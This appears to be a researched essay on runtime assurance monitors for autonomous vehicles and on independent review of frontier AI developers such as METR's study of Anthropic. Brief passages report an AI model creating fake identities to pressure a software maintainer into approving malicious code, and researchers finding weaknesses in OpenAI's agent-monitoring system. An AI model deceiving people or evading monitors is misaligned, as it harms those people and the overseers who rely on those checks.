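Engineers who can't prove that a network is safe can still limit the harm it could do. In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor watches the network during operation and gives control to a simpler backup before the vehicle enters a state it can't recover from. The design works with any untrusted controller, including a person.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did this without any information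 about why the pilot was flying toward the ground.

### The parts of the design

Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, set out NASA's preliminary recommendations for civil aviation. A system that follows them works in five steps:

1. Input checks confirm that sensor data is valid and reaches the right functions.
2. The learning-enabled component proposes an action, such as a turn.
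3. The monitor compares the component's inputs, outputs or internal calculations, or the state of the vehicle, with set limits.
4. If everything is within limits, the switch lets the action through. If not, it disconnects the component.
5. The backup takes over. It may do less than the component did, for example by hovering or landing instead of finishing the mission.

The F-15's flight computers followed this pattern when they disconnected the neural networks and returned to conventional control. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a less drastic version, a filter that changes an unsafe command as little as possible. If a network commands a 10-degree turn and no more than 7 degrees is safe, the filter reduces the turn to 7 degrees.

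NASA's Armstrong center (formerly Dryden) tested a version with several monitors on small drones between 2015 and 2017. One monitor might watch for the ground and another for the edge of the permitted airspace, so the system needs rules for when they conflict. According to a NASA presentation on the project, the rules covered when to put safety before the mission and when to put human life before the vehicle. The work led to an industry standard in October 2017.

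### When the switch has to happen

A vehicle can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit the wall, but it is unsafe because no braking can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup while the backup can still bring the vehicle to safety.

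Suppose a drone flies toward a wall at speed *v* and its backup brakes at a constant rate *a*. The drone takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, so it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The monitor checks only once every *τ* seconds, and the drone can travel a further *vτ* before the next check. The network may keep control only if the distance to the wall, *d*, satisfies:

*d* > *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

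At 10 meters per second, with braking of 5 meters per second squared and a check every 0.2 seconds, the drone travels 2 meters between checks and needs another 10 to brake, for a total of 12 meters. If the engineers forgot the delay and set the limit at 10 meters, the drone could pass a check at 10.1 meters. At the next check it would be 8.1 meters from the wall and start braking, but would still hit it at about 4.4 meters per second. Doubling the speed to 20 meters per second raises the required distance to 44 meters.

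The network could also speed up between checks. If it can accelerate at 3 meters per second squared, the drone could be flying at 10.6 meters per second when the backup takes over, and the required distance rises to 13.3 meters. The monitor doesn't have to predict what the network will do, but it has to allow for the worst that the network could do before the next check. Any delay in the computer or the brakes counts toward *τ* as well. (The numbers are invented.)

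NASA's Langley Research Center has turned this reasoning into a machine-checked proof. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, treat the untrusted controller as a black box and require engineers to prove three things:

- The vehicle starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup can already take over safely.
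- From any safe state, whatever the untrusted controller does between checks, the vehicle stays safe. If the monitor's condition then fails, the backup can still take over safely.
- From any such handover, the backup keeps the vehicle safe for as long as it runs.

None of these proofs involves a network's weights. They do need limits on what the vehicle can physically do, such as its top speed.

In one of their examples, a drone follows another while keeping a minimum distance. The proof showed that the time between the monitor's checks must be no longer than the follower needs to brake from its highest to its lowest permitted speed. The switching distance printed in the paper gets shorter as the delay grows, which appears to be an error because a longer delay requires more room.

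In another example, two drones fly toward each other and the backup moves one of them sideways. Moving a distance *D* sideways with acceleration *A* takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds, so the network must give up control when the gap falls to:

*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*))

where *V* is the top speed of each drone. With *D* = 50 meters, *A* = 4 meters per second squared, *V* = 10 meters per second and a check every half second, the switch must happen at 160 meters. (These numbers are also invented.) Once the drones have passed each other and are more than 50 meters apart, the monitor can return control to the network.

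### The cost of switching too early

An engineer could make the braking drone safer by raising its limit from 12 meters to 50, but the drone might then be useless for inspecting walls. At 2 meters per second, the drone needs only 0.8 meters to stop, so even a monitor with a fixed 12-meter limit would interrupt many safe flights.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) note in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing runtime assurance designs are overly conservative. They used reinforcement learning to search for better switching rules. In experiments with aircraft models, their method guaranteed safety and left the experimental controller in charge more of the time than existing methods did.

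False alarms cause a similar problem. A monitor that checks five times a second makes 18,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor interrupts the drone almost twice an hour. Engineers could require three alarms in a row before it interrupts. Three false alarms in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent, but the two extra checks would add 0.4 seconds of delay. At 10 meters per second, the drone would travel 4 meters in that time, so the limit would have to rise from 12 meters to 16. The errors also may not be independent, because glare that confuses a sensor can last for several seconds.

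Early switching can even make a vehicle less safe, because the backup carries risks of its own. Suppose a network would cause an accident in 1 flight out of 10,000, and the backup is an emergency landing that damages the drone 1 time in 1,000. If the monitor orders a needless landing in one flight out of five, the accident rate from those landings alone is:

0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 flights

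That is twice the rate the monitor was supposed to eliminate. (The numbers are invented.)

### Copilot, Ogma and R2U2

NASA has three tools for building monitors. Copilot is a language for writing them, Ogma turns requirements into Copilot monitors, and R2U2 (Realizable Responsive Unobtrusive Unit) is a ready-made monitor that engineers supply with properties to check. Brat lists Copilot and Ogma as open source, while R2U2 requires a usage agreement.

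| Tool | What engineers write | What the tool produces | What engineers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogma | A requirement in a formal language, such as the output of FRET | A Copilot monitor and the software that connects it to the vehicle | Whether the monitor expresses the intended requirement |
| Copilot | Rules about values that change over time | C code | Whether the C code matches the rules, by proof |
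| R2U2 | Properties in a logic that includes time and probability | A verdict at each moment | Whether the vehicle, the network and the conditions stay within limits |

A Copilot monitor works on streams, which are sequences of values over time. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat. The engineer defines one stream of temperature readings and another that averages the last five. One rule calls a function named "heaton" if the average falls below 18 degrees, and another calls "heatoff" if it rises above 21.

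Copilot turns this into a short C program. An array stores the five latest temperatures, and at each time step the program calculates the average, applies the two rules and replaces the oldest reading. The program uses a fixed amount of memory and contains no loops, which makes its running time easier to predict. The project's own programmers write the functions "heaton" and "heatoff". On an aircraft, the equivalent function could disconnect a neural network.

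Even this small monitor can contain a bad rule. The five stored temperatures all start at 19.5 degrees, so a single faulty reading of 38.2 would raise the average to 23.2 and turn off the heat. The code would be correct, but the engineer's method for smoothing out bad readings would have failed.

Scott and colleagues' tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that the C code calls the same functions with the same values as the original rules at every step, for any sequence of inputs. It doesn't prove that the rules themselves are right. During development, the tool exposed several bugs in Copilot, including one that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. The proof depends on other software, including the compiler that translates the C code for the aircraft's computer. For decimal calculations, the tool checks that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, but it doesn't analyze the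 results.

NASA Langley has flown monitors verified in this way on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team supported the flights with the proof for the C code and with tests of memory use, running time and crashes.

Ogma automates the step before Copilot. It reads a requirement from FRET, the tool that turns restricted English into logic, and writes the monitor. Agogino and colleagues explain that it also writes the code that connects the monitor to common flight and robot software, so programmers don't have to write either by hand and risk making mistakes. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes a difficulty with ICAROUS, NASA's drone software. If each flight has its own requirements, engineers must generate new monitors and reinstall the software before takeoff. They could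 instead write common monitors in advance and fill in the numbers for each flight.

R2U2 can run as ordinary software or on a programmable chip, and it usually gives a verdict every second or tenth of a second. The verdict may be "true", "false" or "maybe", because some properties depend on what happens next. R2U2 can also wait until a fault persists or recurs too often before it triggers the switch, which reduces false alarms at the cost of delay. Agogino and colleagues list properties for the network that follows a runway's centerline, including these:

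- When the aircraft is near the right edge, it must not keep moving right for an extended time.
- The network's outputs must not fluctuate.
- The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.
- If something blocks a sensitive part of the camera's view, a second network must take over.

The time limit addresses the network's known weakness in afternoon light. The monitor enforces the operational design domain but doesn't improve the network itself. The rule about fluctuation is weaker evidence of safety because a network that gives the same wrong answer every time would satisfy it. The last rule replaces one network with another, so the second network would need its own evidence of safety.

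### Ordinary rules for the monitor

NASA's existing rules fit a monitor far better than a network. The braking limit is a written requirement that a programmer can code as a single decision. Testers can try 11.9 and 12.1 meters, and a reviewer can trace the code back to the hazard. Brat and Pai recommend this kind of two-way traceability for monitors, and a level of assurance that matches the severity of the worst accident the monitor has to prevent.

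Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when that controller changes. A project could therefore retrain its network without proving the braking rule again, as long as the drone's top speed and acceleration still matched the assumptions.

The sources disagree about how much this reduces a project's duty to assure the network itself. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current edition of the standard that grew out of the Armstrong flights, offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design. Brat and Pai hold that a project must still assure the component itself. Hobbs and colleagues similarly expect designers to have some confidence in the main controller. The calculation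 about emergency landings supports the stricter view, since a poor network would repeatedly trigger a backup that has its own risks.

### Hazards that only the network can see

A monitor for the lander's rock detector could check altitude, speed and fuel by ordinary rules. But if the network were its only source of information about rocks, the monitor could not detect when the network mistook a rock for safe ground, and it would let the landing continue.

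The runway example has the same weakness. A rule about the right edge of the runway works if the aircraft's position comes from GPS. If the position comes from the camera network, an aircraft 9 meters to the right of the centerline may appear to be on it, and the monitor will not detect the error.

Brat and Pai want the monitor and the backup to receive trusted inputs. In the design that Agogino and colleagues describe, the monitor may also read unverified signals, including the network's own. Those signals can help it detect abnormal behavior in the network, but they can't establish that a stable, consistent answer is correct. Engineers need a second source to check the answer, such as a small lidar that measures only the chosen landing spot. They could also restrict the network to conditions in which tests have shown it to be reliable.

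*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that controllers relying on learned perception should not have unconstrained authority over safety-critical behavior. This advice is sound, but a monitor can enforce constraints only on what it can measure.

The backup can also be left with no safe action. Brat and Pai recommend proving that the backup is safe from any state in which it might have to take over. That can't be proved for a lander close to the ground with too little fuel to climb, because continuing and aborting are both dangerous. The project would have to require the decision to continue or abort earlier, while the lander could still climb away, and accept that the monitor can't correct a mistake after that point.

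### Whether the backup fails independently

As with the camera network and the hinge switch, engineers can multiply the failure rates of a network and its backup only if the failures are independent. If they are, a network that fails in 1 landing out of 1,000 and a backup that fails in 1 out of 10,000 would fail together in 1 landing out of 10 million.

The best-known test of such an assumption is a 1986 experiment that NASA partly funded. It tested N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on the answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had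 to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

Knight and Leveson then gave the programs a million random test cases and compared their answers with those of a version they trusted. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates implied that two or more would fail together on about 126 of the tests. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

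The programmers made some of the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points form a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed the mistakes on gaps in the programmers' understanding of mathematics, not on the specification. Separating the programmers did not prevent these mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

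The experiment covered a single problem and fairly short programs, written mostly by people with less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs and that N-version systems could still be useful. Advocates of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of inaccuracy. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley center took a similar position in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluding that arguments for independence were not strong enough to make it an axiom.

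The question is relevant again because AI has made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to generate many versions from one specification. Versions from the same model could easily share mistakes, so anyone who relies on a vote among them should measure how often they fail together.

Runtime assurance is on firmer ground than N-version programming, because the backup doesn't do the same job as the network. A braking routine is unlikely to share a network's misunderstanding of shadows. But the two may share a camera, a power supply, a computer or a wrong assumption about the vehicle. Suppose that 1 percent of the network's failures come from a cause that also disables the backup. The chance that both fail from that cause is:

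0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

In this invented example, that is 100 times the rate of 1 in 10 million, and making the backup ten times more reliable would hardly reduce the higher rate. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that engineers identify everything the main component and its monitor share, and ensure that whatever makes the component fail does not also disable the monitor. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flights of small drones that followed this principle. The safety functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot, assessed risk in real time, and could start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot.

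### The AI-planned drives on Mars

A Mars rover's operators have time to check a plan before they send it, unlike the F-16 student's instructor, who couldn't help him quickly enough. On December 8 and 10, 2025, the Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the lab used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to choose waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally choose the waypoints and place them no more than about 100 meters apart.

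The model ran on Earth and used orbital images and terrain slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. It then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-meter segments, critiqued and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL's rovers use.

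JPL then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

Engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In the one example Anthropic gives, ground images showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than orbital images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009.

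JPL doesn't mention these corrections and describes the route as the AI's work, without input from human route planners. The two accounts are compatible if the planners changed the route only after the model had finished it. They are harder to reconcile on which images the AI used. JPL states that it used the same imagery as human planners, while Anthropic states that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures. Anthropic's more specific account would explain how the reviewers found something the model had missed, because they had another view of the same ground. A monitor needs such a view when a hazard is hard to see.

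The rover drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second. Its onboard AutoNav system also protected it. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), AutoNav takes pictures as the rover moves, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and steers between the waypoints. Perseverance has used it for more than 90 percent of its total distance. Claude therefore influenced where the rover went but did not directly control its wheels.

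Two successful drives are a small sample. Even if every ten-meter segment counted as an independent trial, about 46 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 percent. The drives also tested the whole process, including the human corrections and AutoNav, so they don't measure the failure rate of the model alone. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that the method will cut planning time in half. That would be a benefit as long as they don't save the time by reviewing less.

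### Authority on board and in mission control

Other software makes decisions on the rover itself. Perseverance has used On Board Planner since October 5, 2023. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes it as AI that adjusts the rover's schedule to current conditions and to how long activities actually take. If a drive ends early, for example, the planner can start the next task instead of leaving the rover idle. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10 percent. Although the planner has authority over the schedule, it is not a trained network, so its performance is not evidence of how one would behave in the same role.

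Learned components have had direct control mainly in flight tests, including tests of the F-15's networks and the collision avoidance network that Liu and colleagues analyzed. The collision avoidance network could turn the aircraft by no more than 3 degrees per second. This cap limits how violently the aircraft can maneuver, but it doesn't ensure that it turns the right way or far enough.

*The Role of AI in JSC Engineering*, by Wang and Delgado, describes a digital assistant that Johnson Space Center is developing to advise the mission control engineers who support the Orion capsule's flight software. When Orion reports a fault, the assistant searches flight rules and records of earlier problems and uses several language models to summarize what it finds. It runs on local computers and shows its sources. The engineers make the decisions and can check an answer against the flight rule behind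 it. They will find it harder to notice a relevant rule that the assistant missed, so they still need to know the rules well enough to search for themselves.

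## Independent review of frontier AI developers

The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, still decide how far outsiders may check their work. NASA's project managers lose that choice once the agency's rules require the reviewers in Fairmont to check their mission. Outside review of AI developers expanded quickly in 2026, and some of it now resembles NASA's, but the reviewers rarely send their findings to anyone with the power to act on them.

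### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates frontier models. In 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The speedup matters because a company whose models help build their successors could develop new models faster than it can check their safety.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. The review took about 27 person-weeks. NASA's 22 Orion analysts would do the same amount of work within a week and a half.

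METR called the access unprecedented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its list of what Anthropic provided:

- measurements from pretraining, the long first stage of training, and from reinforcement learning
- the computing power used for training in each area
- benchmark scores for internal models
- analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's work
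- forecasts of a future model's results.

The access also had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring this allocation for the public, along with two other things. Anthropic has published its own figures for the allocation, but METR did not get to verify them.

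### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
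|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

At 1.9 times the old speed, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. The confidence interval understates the figure's uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to compare. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

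METR attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, to AI. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its old level without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An engineer who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the training runs, and all ten may fail.

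Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the overall judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and that METR could disclose the removal and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

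Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot tell whether it points toward 1.3 or 3.

### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to Brinsa, the public version of the company's August 2026 risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 for the speed-up factor. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent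 with the central estimate but understated how close the company might be to doubling its pace of research.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the company's July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days after METR published this review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones, so the filing doesn't settle whether METR was right about the July 15 models.

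METR and Anthropic had disagreed before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. One weakness was a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. The report also relied on nonpublic evidence, and METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. By November, METR could at least tell readers which missing evidence had affected its conclusions.

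### The comparison with Fairmont

| Question | NASA's IV&V program | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | NASA, normally from a budget outside the project's control | METR, apart from free use of Anthropic's models |
| Who chooses what to examine? | The analysts, after negotiating a plan with the project | METR, within the access that Anthropic allowed |
| When does access begin? | While NASA is still assessing the project's feasibility | On August 12, four weeks after the date of the models in the August report |
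| What do reviewers see? | Source code, data and development records | Internal measurements, forecasts and staff, but not the unreleased models themselves |
| Must the developer answer? | Yes, and the program tracks each issue until it is closed | METR's published terms mention no such duty |
| Who can stop the work? | NASA's managers | Anthropic's managers |

Fairmont's analysts can question a requirement before anyone writes code for it, whereas METR reviewed a finished report about models that Anthropic's staff were already using. A review before public release could also come too late, because a model may be used inside the company for months to help build its successor.

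Anthropic has since moved closer to NASA's timing. It announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for every frontier developer to embed evaluators who would report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. An evaluator who follows a model through training could warn of a problem while it is still easy to fix.

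Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several. OpenAI says that it has patched those affecting its production systems, but METR has not verified this. A NASA project that claimed to have fixed a serious fault would normally have to show its reviewers the evidence.

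Neither group of reviewers can stop anything by itself. The Fairmont reviewers report their findings to senior managers, many of whom did not build the system, while METR reports first to the company that built the models and then to the public.

### A government evaluator

The United Kingdom's government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, under an earlier name, to test advanced models. Public money funds it, as it does Fairmont, so it doesn't need a developer's fees or a donor's approval. But the government gave it no legal power to demand a model or block a release, and it has relied on companies' cooperation for early access.

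Its staff test models directly, which METR did not do in its study of Anthropic's research. Direct testing can reveal behavior that doesn't appear in a company's records. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during one of the institute's tests, its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Outside evaluators therefore need safeguards of their own, since their tests can affect people who never agreed to take part.

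The institute can also publish on trends that no single company has reason to report. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning that a human could check. Fairmont has a similar advantage because its analysts can apply lessons from one mission to the next.

### Laws that require or organize audits

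Several US states have begun to write outside review of AI developers into law. Some of their proposals use the term "independent verification organization" for a private body that a government approves to check these developers. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, credits the idea to an organization called Fathom.

| Measure | What it would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Require annual outside audits of large developers | Signed July 6, 2026; audits start in 2028 |
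| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Set out how verification organizations assess AI, and create a registry of auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
| New York bills S10373 and A11636 | Add third-party verification to the state's AI safety law | Introduced in May and July 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | Order a study of verification organizations | Signed April 13, 2026 |
| Federal "Great American AI Act" | License the organizations and oversee them | Discussion draft, published by July 2026 |

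Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that requires third-party safety audits. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later (law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The developer hires the auditor and must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form (law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor). The developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards (law firm DLA Piper, 2026).

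An Illinois auditor would have a right of access that METR lacked, because Anthropic could refuse METR's requests. But the auditor would answer a narrower question. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits confirm whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks. In NASA's terms, this is verification without validation. For example, if a framework requires a company to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and the company runs a weak test every time, an auditor could find full compliance even though the test would miss a dangerous model.

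Because the developer hires the auditor, someone needs to oversee the auditor, as NASA's surveillance teams do when a company chooses its own verifier. Federal licensing under the draft bill would serve a similar purpose, since an auditor that was too lenient with its clients could lose its license. California's registry, which the trade publication CIO Dive describes as setting standards for independence, transparency and integrity, is also a step toward such oversight.

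New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act with a requirement for annual outside audits, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* noted that pending amendments could remove that requirement. In July, DLA Piper described Illinois as the only state with such a requirement, which implies that the amendments did remove New York's. The bills in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would restore outside verification.

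### Voluntary pledges

Developers will hire auditors before any state requires them to. On September 29, 2026, companies signed an accord at the White House that had no deadlines. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves". In December, the administration announced dates it had agreed with the six signers, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire external auditors and form internal safety monitoring teams by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

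The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit. An auditor with enough influence could use that month to improve the standards, as Fairmont's analysts do with requirements, but otherwise it would have to accept them as they are.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is looser still. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9, 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common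 limits on risk. Because each company decides when testing is appropriate, no one could show that it had broken the promise. A NASA reviewer would reject "where appropriate" in a requirement for the same reason they would reject "deploy the array safely".

### A developer with no single customer

NASA pays for its spacecraft, so it can refuse delivery from a contractor or keep the vehicle on the ground. No one has that power over a frontier AI developer, because a frontier model has many buyers and one who refuses it gives up only their own use. For example, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked Claude's commands before sending them to Mars, which protected one rover but did not affect anything else the model did.

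A regulator can play a role similar to the customer's. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for not complying. This is closer than an audit to NASA's power to refuse delivery, but a recall can't undo what happened while the model was in use or retrieve downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

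Amodei's own comparison is with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Banking is a better fit than NASA in one way, because banks, like AI developers, have many customers rather than a single buyer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's at any time. METR's experience supports the objection, since Anthropic ended the check on computing power before it produced a result. Giving evaluators a legal right of access would address the objection without changing much about their daily work.

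### Secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic argues that malicious actors could use some of its safety information, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Publishing methods that speed up research could also accelerate the AI race that worries the evaluators.

NASA's practice suggests that a review can be thorough even when the material stays secret. Fairmont's analysts handle proprietary and classified material, which NASA doesn't have to publish because the managers who decide on the mission can see the evidence. At Anthropic, METR saw the evidence but had no authority, and the legislators who do have authority have not seen it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A confidential report to a regulator would be a less confrontational way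 to get the evidence to someone with authority.

The subject of a review also affects how much a company needs to hide. A study of how fast a company's research is moving involves its trade secrets more directly than a study of whether its agents misbehave. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their makers' wishes. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.

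### How independent the reviewers are

Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. During the 2026 assessment, one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who didn't have the conflict reviewed that person's work.

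Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly questioned Anthropic's August report. METR's criticism is evidence that it will contradict a company it depends on for access. The pressure from that dependence remains, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement more easily than the operational one, because it cannot do this work without Anthropic's permission.

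Fairmont's analysts are independent of the projects they review but not of NASA. The agency can reduce their budget, though it can't easily let a project deny them access. METR has nearly the opposite problem, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic for its budget but Anthropic can deny it access. A stronger body would have public or pooled industry funding and a legal right of access. None of the American measures in the table clearly provides both.

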